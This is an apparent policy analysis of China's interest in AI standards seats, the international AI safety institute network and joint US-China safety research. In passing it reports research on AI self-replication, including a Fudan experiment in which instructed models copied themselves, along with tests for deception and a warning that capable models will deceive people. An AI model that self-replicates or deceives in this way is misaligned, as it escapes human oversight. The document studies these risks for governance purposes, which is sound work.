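SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018, although its chair and committee manager were both American, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). China has since built a large national committee that mirrors SC 42, whose secretariat is at a government standards institute. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended the Chinese committee's meetings in December 2025, according to *SACSC42 2nd Standards Week 2025* (2026), a report from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

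By July 2025, the committee's international group had led six published international standards and submitted two more proposals (SESEC, *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting*, 2025). It had also adopted two of SC 42's main standards, on AI terminology and AI management systems, for use in China.

China has leadership posts elsewhere in JTC 1. SESEC reports that a Chinese expert chairs the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, and another leads a group that China had pushed to create on neuromorphic computing (computers modelled on the brain). Both fields are young, so a newcomer probably has less trouble winning a post. At the ITU, Chinese companies were proposing standards for facial recognition by 2019, and a Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, led the organisation from 2015 to 2022.

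This shows that China already helps set AI standards and doesn't need an invitation, but it doesn't prove that China controls them. The six standards could be important or obscure, and other countries had to vote for them.

Market access is one of at least three reasons China puts so much work into standards. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a company whose products meet a standard has less to change before selling abroad. SC 42 also cooperates with the committee that writes AI standards for the European Union. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that in April 2023 it re-established a group for this purpose under the Vienna Agreement, which lets European bodies adopt ISO texts. Influence in SC 42 can therefore reach the European market, although the Europeans can write their own standards.

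Patents are another reason for China to want a seat in standards bodies. If companies cannot follow a standard without using a patented invention, the patent's owner can charge them for it, as Huawei does with mobile phone standards. Patents probably matter less in SC 42, because a standard on vocabulary or management requires few inventions.

China also cares about status. In November 2026, members of the International Telecommunication Union re-elected Cheng Jianjun, a director of China's state-owned National Data Group, to the 12-member board that interprets the treaty on radio frequencies. Xinhua presented this as recognition of Chinese experts' fairness and skill, and as a sign that other countries expect China to play a larger part. It also said China had led international standards in several important fields.

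### What could other countries add to the seats China has?

China already has seats in ISO and the ITU, so an offer would have to include something new to attract it. In the earlier formula, s (the share of a benefit that a country can get without a deal) is 1 for these seats.

Leadership posts are the obvious thing to offer, but they are filled by election. Each ITU member state has one vote, according to the ITU, so Washington could promise to support China's candidates but could not guarantee that they would win. The timing is also bad, because members filled the five top posts in November 2026 for terms that run through 2030, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). The winners come from the United States, Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia.

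American officials would also dislike the idea, because Washington would be giving up part of what it campaigned for at the ITU. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, describes years of conflict there between the United States and its allies, who wanted companies and civil society to keep sharing in the management of the internet, and China and Russia, who wanted governments in control. Alexander, a former American official, sees victories by democratic countries' candidates as important for an open internet.

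China can also win posts without American help. It kept its seat on the ITU's 48-member Council, which it has held since 1972, and Xinhua expects Cheng to chair the radio board in 2027 under the board's own rules. In SC 42, the members approve convenors for three-year terms. The United States would give up little by supporting a Chinese convenor, but a convenor manages the drafting and cannot decide what the members accept. China would welcome the gesture but probably not make a safety commitment in return.

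Mutual recognition of tests could be worth more than a seat. Two governments would agree that a model tested in one country does not need the same test in the other. This would save companies time and give Chinese testing bodies standing abroad. The governments would first need to agree on how to run the tests and which risks to cover. China could start from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which its most influential AI standards body published in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment calls it a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks and ways to reduce them.

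Among other things, Chinese rules require companies to check that their models do not produce politically sensitive content. No American regulator would recognise that requirement, so an agreement would have to cover only shared dangers, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

More importantly, passing a test would not open the American market. Global Times reports that in October 2026 the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, citing risks to data security and supply chains. A certificate showing that DeepSeek's model refuses to help make a weapon would not address either concern. Recognition by the EU or Southeast Asian countries might be more useful to Chinese companies, but the US cannot offer that.

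### The network that left China out

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. In May 2024, governments meeting in Seoul issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. The Australian Department of Industry describes that statement as the foundation for the safety-institute network's work.

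The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with a meeting in San Francisco. Its founding mission, according to the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, was to align members' technical work on AI safety research, testing and guidance. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed that the network also work towards common standards for safety frameworks, in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities.

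China was not a member of the safety-institute network, which the United States was the first to chair. At the time, China had no official institute to represent it, and several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become one, so its absence may have had a practical cause as well as a political one.

American policy changed a few months later. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That June, the United States renamed its safety institute CAISI. In December the network also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

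The network dropped the word "safety" from its name and narrowed its focus to how to measure what AI systems can do. It met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance document, which tells independent testers how to choose tests, compare results and draw out a model's full ability (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). The members are still the original ten: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

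China should find a narrower network easier to join, because it would not have to accept anyone else's view of how to regulate AI. A seat may also be worth less than it was in 2024. The network publishes its guidance, so Chinese testers can follow it without China being a member. Membership would let China help shape the next guidance document, take part in joint tests, see whatever members share privately, and be recognized as one of the countries that decide how to measure AI.

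### China's counterpart

At the Paris summit, China announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its counterpart to the safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the association as a bid for inclusion after the network of safety institutes had left China out.

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and research groups under the industry ministry. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* compares it with the Canadian and French institutes, which are also networks. The British and American institutes, by contrast, began as new government bodies.

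The fullest study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), drew on dozens of interviews and found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who presented it in Paris, said it had government support, but it remained unclear which ministry was responsible.

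CnAISDA does not test models itself, but three of its members do, including BAAI. Some of their tests cover catastrophic dangers, such as advice on making chemical weapons, though Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. They conclude that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad, and that the government probably supported it mostly to take part in global discussions.

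The creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the best evidence that China values a seat. Chinese experts spent more than a year working towards a body that foreign institutes would recognise, and their government let them present it at a summit to which Xi had sent a vice premier as his special envoy (Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*). But creating CnAISDA cost very little, and the government would probably have given it some money if it badly wanted a seat.

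Twenty months later, China still had no single specialised body for AI safety, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Several ministries and agencies share the work. Money is part of the difference from other countries. Lee and Hedlin put the British institute's annual budget at almost $90 million but the American one's at only $15 million, so a small budget clearly doesn't prevent membership.

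### Does China accept when others invite it?

China has accepted a seat at international AI safety talks before. Despite strong criticism, Britain invited it to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China attended and, alongside the United States and the European Union, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

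The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Singer and colleagues, three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee it. One was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who sat on its expert advisory panel. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, helped write the report.

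In both cases China took part on the same terms as the others, and no one offered it technology in return. Taking part also committed it to little, since the declaration imposed no binding duties and the report only describes evidence. China sent a representative to the ministers' meeting in Seoul in May 2024 but did not join their statement. Beijing apparently likes to be included, but it still considers what each text says before signing.

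Chinese companies also adopted a foreign idea without China having a seat in the network. The developer Zhipu signed the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul, and two more Chinese developers signed at the Paris summit in February 2025. A Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry also wrote its own version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues think ideas may spread more reliably through this kind of informal adoption than through formal institutions, provided they fit China's own interests. If so, membership is less necessary for safety than its supporters assume.

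### Why invite China?

Shared tests are the strongest reason for China to want a seat. Two laboratories can get very different scores from the same model if one gives it more time or better tools. If Chinese and foreign institutes used the same methods, evaluators in London could give weight to a Chinese finding that a model was safe. This matters most for open-weight models, because Chinese institutes could find problems before release if the developers cooperated.

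Early warning is a weaker reason for China to want a seat. CnAISDA's founding text calls for early warning thresholds for systems that could cause catastrophe, so its members would presumably welcome a discussion of them. But the network compares methods and does not issue warnings, and the United States and China already plan to use their own channel for serious incidents. Lee and Hedlin point out that companies in neither country currently give their governments the information such a channel would need. A seat in the network would not make companies share it.

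A seat in the safety-institute network could help with another gap in the channel, though. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked who would be at each end of the line. Several Chinese bodies could fill that role, and the network could press China to choose one because an institute must be able to say whom it represents.

### Why keep China out?

Tests for dangerous AI abilities can reveal dangerous information. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires difficult questions and correct answers, and a hostile reader could learn from both. A developer could also train a model on the questions so that it passes the test. American officials also worry that technical cooperation would improve Chinese systems with military uses.

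Members already handle part of this problem among themselves. Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", which means explaining a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive biological, nuclear or cyber data and techniques for defeating a model's safeguards. The same rule could apply to China, which would make its membership safer but withhold the material a capable testing body would most want.

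American law is another obstacle. The US government has put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts what American organisations can supply to it, and members of Congress have proposed limits on AI research with China. Other countries in the network have more freedom. Singapore's government has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and the British institute has contacted Chinese organisations. These contacts give China some of what membership would offer, without a decision by all ten members.

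China might also hesitate to join. The American institute, now called CAISSI, studies Chinese models partly to judge the threat they pose to American security, and it has tested how well some of them can attack software. If China joined, its officials would work alongside the institute that publishes those results. They would probably demand an equal right to test American models, and Washington would have to arrange that or explain why China shouldn't have the same right.

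American politics could keep China out of the safety-institute network before anyone discussed these details. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The network does not regulate AI, and the United States is already a member, but the Trump administration is still unlikely to campaign for a Chinese seat. Britain could hardly bring China in against American wishes.

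### What could the members ask for in return?

The commitment would have to be small and closely related to the network's own work. Members could ask China to name one institute with its own staff and budget, and to have it publish safety tests of leading Chinese models. This would be a real change, since half of China's leading developers publish no safety test results. Open weights would make the results easy to check.

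China might agree, because the institute would cost little and would strengthen the Chinese experts who already want more testing. Beijing would probably object most to having a single institute, since that means choosing one of several rival organisations, which it avoided doing in 2025. It would also refuse if the members asked more of China than of themselves, and some of them test far less than Britain does.

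China would not accept limits on training or open-weight releases in exchange for a seat. The seat is worth too little, and a threat to withhold the invitation would be hard to believe because China could see that the members wanted shared tests for their own protection.

### Does WAICO make the seat less valuable?

China leads WAICO, the organisation it founded in July 2026, so an invitation to become the eleventh member of a network that others designed looks less flattering. WAICO also intends to harmonise technical standards, which could let China promote its own among developing countries without first winning a vote in ISO.

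WAICO is a poor substitute for the technical side of the network. China is its only known member with frontier developers, so no other member can offer experience testing models more capable than China's. It also has no G7 or EU members, so agreement on standards within WAICO would not get Chinese products into those markets. In the formula, WAICO raises s for status but leaves it low for testing and market access.

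The two memberships are compatible. CnAISDA's founding text puts the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and gives the safety institutes an active part beside it, so Chinese officials could join the network without appearing to abandon their usual position. Exchanging observers might be easier still, with CnAISDA attending the network's meetings and Britain, as coordinator, attending WAICO's. Neither side would be joining the other's group as a latecomer. Observers would hear about methods but see no dangerous test data, so the exchange would carry little risk, and China would have no reason to concede much in return.

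## Do Chinese scientists and laboratories value joint AI safety research?

Many of China's best-known AI scientists value joint safety research. Since 2023 they have called for shared funding, researcher exchanges and ways to check whether others keep their promises, in statements signed with Western colleagues. Chinese AI companies have shown less interest, and the government praises cooperation while restricting some of the contacts that cooperation needs. Joint research could be useful to both countries, but it would be a poor offer in exchange for a Chinese concession, because the United States would benefit from safer Chinese AI too.

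### What have the scientists signed?

The best-known joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings between senior scientists from China and the West. Its four founders are Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and runs Tsinghua University's AI college. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese company Baidu.

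In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They said, for example, that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The signatories also called for visiting researcher programmes and asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

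The scientists came closest to asking for joint research at the Venice meeting that September. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called the meeting's statement the group's most substantive consensus so far, though the Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, had hosted the meeting. The scientists proposed international funds for independent research on safety and verification, meaning methods for confirming what a developer or another state says about its AI. They thought countries would have more trust in verification methods they developed together.

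The 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In April 2026 the group turned to a more immediate danger, warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year and that biological misuse would soon follow (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). The signatories asked governments to commit to coordinated prevention and build strong testing capacity.

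More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting report, the Singapore Consensus, divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It argues that competitors could share some safety research without losing an advantage, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. None of the participants promised to fund the research.

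None of these texts makes cooperation conditional on chips or access to American models. The scientists wanted safety research for its own sake, and some had wanted it for years. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes, to a small group of scientists who were already worried in the late 2010s.

It is harder to tell how far the Chinese signatories speak for anyone else. The meetings attract people who already take extreme risks seriously, and signing does not commit any laboratory or ministry to anything. But the Chinese signatories are not outsiders. Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan among CnAISDA's leaders, and quotes Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI, an American research institute that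 wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, had an obvious reason to look for encouraging quotations, though the quotations are real.

### Do they actually work together?

Joint publications are better evidence of interest in collaboration than declarations are. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, reports that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of American researchers' foreign co-authors, and it still ranked first in 2022, the last full year of the paper's data.

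That figure overstates how closely the two countries collaborate. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, so China has the largest share of a small part of the field. Paper counts also don't distinguish two people working side by side from a Chinese student who moved to California and kept an old affiliation. The data end before most of the events that made the subject politically sensitive.

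Newer projects tend to involve several countries and a non-profit organisation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* announces a working group on testing AI models for dangerous biological abilities. The Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, runs the group with Concordia AI of Beijing. The members come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that develop or run such tests. The group's existence suggests that private organisations can do sensitive work that their governments would find awkward.

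Chinese scientists also have partners outside America. Beijing Normal University reports that Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge launched an international research network on AI development and governance at a conference in 2025. An American offer of joint research would therefore have to provide something that Cambridge or Singapore could not.

### What do Chinese laboratories publish?

Concordia AI's 2025 survey found that the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. Much of this work comes from universities and state-backed institutes. In one well-known experiment, researchers at Fudan University gave two open-weight models tools and told them to make working copies of themselves on a computer. Meta's Llama succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's Qwen in nine out of ten. Because the models were given the tools and told to do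 this, the result is not evidence that a model would try to escape by itself. The researchers were nonetheless testing one of the red lines from the Beijing dialogue, and they published an unflattering result about a Chinese model.

In July 2025 Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds its own models, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory then tested a range of models for seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. It set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, although several crossed yellow ones.

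The commercial developers publish less on safety. DeepSeek did include a safety assessment in its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, and admitted that users could get many more harmful answers by phrasing requests to evade the safeguards. But half of China's leading developers publish no safety test results, and they are unlikely to be eager for joint tests.

Companies may value safety research more when it also improves their products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers and much more useful to customers. American officials would worry about sharing such research because it would help a competitor.

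### What can rivals study together?

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether any joint project could make AI in general more dangerous, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets outside AI (such as weaknesses in a power grid), or let a partner do harm (for instance, by hiding a back door in shared software). They conclude that research on verification and common protocols carries less risk than shared infrastructure or joint work on testing methods.

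Siddiqui and another contributor worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, so one would expect them to favour cooperation. The paper also assesses only the risks of cooperating, not the benefits or how much Beijing would want them.

#### Verification methods

Each side would learn how to confirm a specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model or whether it used a particular dataset, and ideally nothing more. The Open Skies Treaty worked roughly this way. Countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own.

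In practice, developing verification tools together could leak sensitive information. Engineers who design a monitoring device for chips may need to know a great deal about the chips, and inspectors in a data centre would see how its owners protect it. A partner could also hide a flaw in a tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make it riskier to plant one.

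The United States and the Soviet Union did joint research on a similar problem in 1988. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country measured a test at the other's site, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan. The measuring cables near the bomb could have picked up signals that revealed its design, so the verification rules agreed in 1990 allowed for devices to block all signals except those the inspectors needed. Both countries ratified the 1974 treaty that year.

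Both sides wanted to know whether the method worked, and each gave the other the same access, so neither had to pay the other.

#### Protocols and testing

Most protocols, or agreed procedures, record what experts already know. The two countries could, for instance, define what counts as a serious AI incident, which would give their new warning channel a clearer purpose. Each would learn how the other classifies accidents, but little sensitive information would leak. They could also agree on how to protect unreleased models from theft without describing their own security systems. The main danger is that officials may use the drafting to favour their own companies.

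Testing methods are more sensitive to share. Good testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, since a weak test could miss a dangerous ability, but developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. Early testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly raised its scores, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. A precise measure of how well a model designs pathogens would also help someone who wanted to improve that ability.

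Both sides could still gain from work on the reliability of tests, such as finding ways to tell whether a model saw the questions in training. American testers could learn whether safeguards that work in English fail in Chinese. Chinese testers would probably learn more than the Americans, because American companies and institutes have tested stronger models.

#### Shared infrastructure

Some infrastructure for AI safety research is software, such as the testing platforms Inspect, published by Britain's safety institute, and Moonshot, offered by Singapore. Chinese researchers can already download both, so nobody can offer access to either one as a reward.

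A shared computing cluster would be worth a lot more. Safety experiments on large models need many chips, and researchers could also test methods for verifying how a joint cluster is used. Each country could see what the other was running there, which would make secret military use harder but not impossible. Anything a Chinese engineer learned about running a large cluster would also be useful at home.

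The cluster is the only one of these projects that could work as an inducement, because it would give Chinese researchers computing power that the export controls keep scarce. Washington would also like it least. A small version, below the limit in the November rule on rented computing, could be enough for academic experiments on small open-weight models, but no Chinese official would accept a limit on frontier training in exchange for it.

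### Why did nuclear safety help succeed with Moscow and stall with Beijing?

Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American nuclear safety help to rivals suggests that the technology limits what even willing governments can share. In the early 1960s, American officials gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. Both governments wanted to prevent an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough that American experts could explain the idea without revealing how their bombs worked.

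Later safety systems were more closely tied to the weapon's design or a site's routines. Ding found that sharing these systems took close cooperation and trust. Much of what a recipient needs is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and cannot easily write down. In the article, as quoted in Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he calls such cooperation "crucial to building the trust" that scientists need before they will share this knowledge.

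Joint AI safety research requires trust, which itself comes from working together. American and Russian laboratories got around this problem by starting with harmless physics. Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart at Sarov ran joint experiments on strong magnetic fields in 1993. They later moved on to protecting plutonium and uranium from theft, and that work continued for well over a decade.

The exchange with China also began in 1994. Scientists from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to verify arms control agreements and how to guard nuclear material. In July 1998, at an institute near Beijing, they demonstrated a system for protecting and accounting for such material. The Chinese learned modern security methods, and the Americans got a first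 look at how China protected and accounted for its nuclear material.

The cooperation ended less than a year later. In May 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. China denied it, and a group of experts at Stanford criticised much of the committee's evidence. Los Alamos had already dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of spying. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information. In May 1999 American bombs also hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing suspended its arms control talks with Washington.

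The most famous alleged theft, of the W-88 warhead design, supposedly happened in the 1980s, before the laboratories began working together. So the exchange did not need to leak anything to become politically impossible. AI researchers would face the same danger. If Washington accused a Chinese company of stealing a model, American scientists with Chinese partners might have to explain themselves to Congress even if their own project was unrelated.

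The Russian and Chinese cases also differ in how much the laboratories needed American money. Russian laboratories could hardly pay their staff after the Soviet collapse, and American contracts helped keep them going, so safety cooperation was a real inducement. China's weapons laboratories did not depend on American money in the 1990s, and its AI institutes do not depend on it now.

### What stands in the way now?

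Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement between the United States and China in 1979. It lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions, and the two governments renewed it that December for five years in a much narrower form. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies. The State Department said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. Universities and companies can still cooperate without it, but a joint government project on testing AI would need a separate basis.

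Travel has become harder in both directions. In 2020 Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to China's programme for sharing technology between civilian and military bodies, and Joe Biden kept the rule. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio threatened to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Trump soon said that Chinese students were welcome, but the conflicting statements could make it harder for a young researcher to plan a two-year project. None of the five IDAIS meetings has taken place in the United States.

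China has its own restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. A 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to documents and data that concern national security but did not clearly define them, so an engineer could not be sure that describing an unpublished test to an American colleague was legal.

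These rules are better evidence of the Chinese government's priorities than friendly speeches are. Officials seem happy for a few senior professors to discuss AI risks abroad, but they are much more nervous about letting the engineers who build the models do the same. Joint research on verification or testing would need those engineers. Washington cannot remove the Chinese restrictions, but it could make visas for safety researchers more predictable, which Chinese scientists would welcome and which would require little of Washington.

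### Does Bessent's statement change this?

In a November 2026 speech, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States and China "expect to exchange best practices" for testing models before release, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The plan involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

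Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a shared goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. Bessent described something close to coordination, since officials could swap written procedures without letting anyone into a laboratory. The British and American institutes went much further in 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

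He also chose one of the more delicate subjects. If the officials exchange only general procedures, the risk is small, but they may learn little that is not already public.

Bessent's earlier comments may not have helped. During the Beijing summit in May, he said the Americans would "put in US best practices, US values" on AI models and then "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He added that he did not think the two countries would be having the discussion if China were ahead. Chinese officials who remembered this might expect the Americans to lecture them in November rather than exchange views. Still, Bessent offered China no payment for taking part.

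### Would China make a concession to get it?

Joint safety research probably gives China no significant incentive to accept a deal. China can get much of the research's value without one (a high s in the earlier formula), because scientists publish most of it. The unpublished part is worth more, but it consists largely of dangerous test material that the United States would not share. A threat to withhold the rest would not be believable, because the United States would want Chinese developers to use any method that prevents accidents.

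Demanding something in return for cooperation might even do harm, by reducing the influence of the Chinese scientists who can now tell their government that safety research is good for China.

Joint research could help with a bargain without being the benefit offered to China. Many of the larger exchanges, such as chips for limits on releasing dangerous models, fail partly because neither side could check the other's conduct. If Chinese and American engineers built verification methods together, cheating would be easier to detect, and China might be able to prove its compliance without opening its laboratories to inspectors. That would make a commitment less burdensome (a lower C) and give China more reason to believe American promises (a higher p).

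When American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, there was already a treaty that could use their results. AI researchers have no such treaty, and a method that works on today's chips could be out of date before politicians need it. Still, there is reason to start now, because the work takes years and the first steps are cheap. Two universities could begin by testing whether they can prove to each other which data was used to train a small open-weight model.
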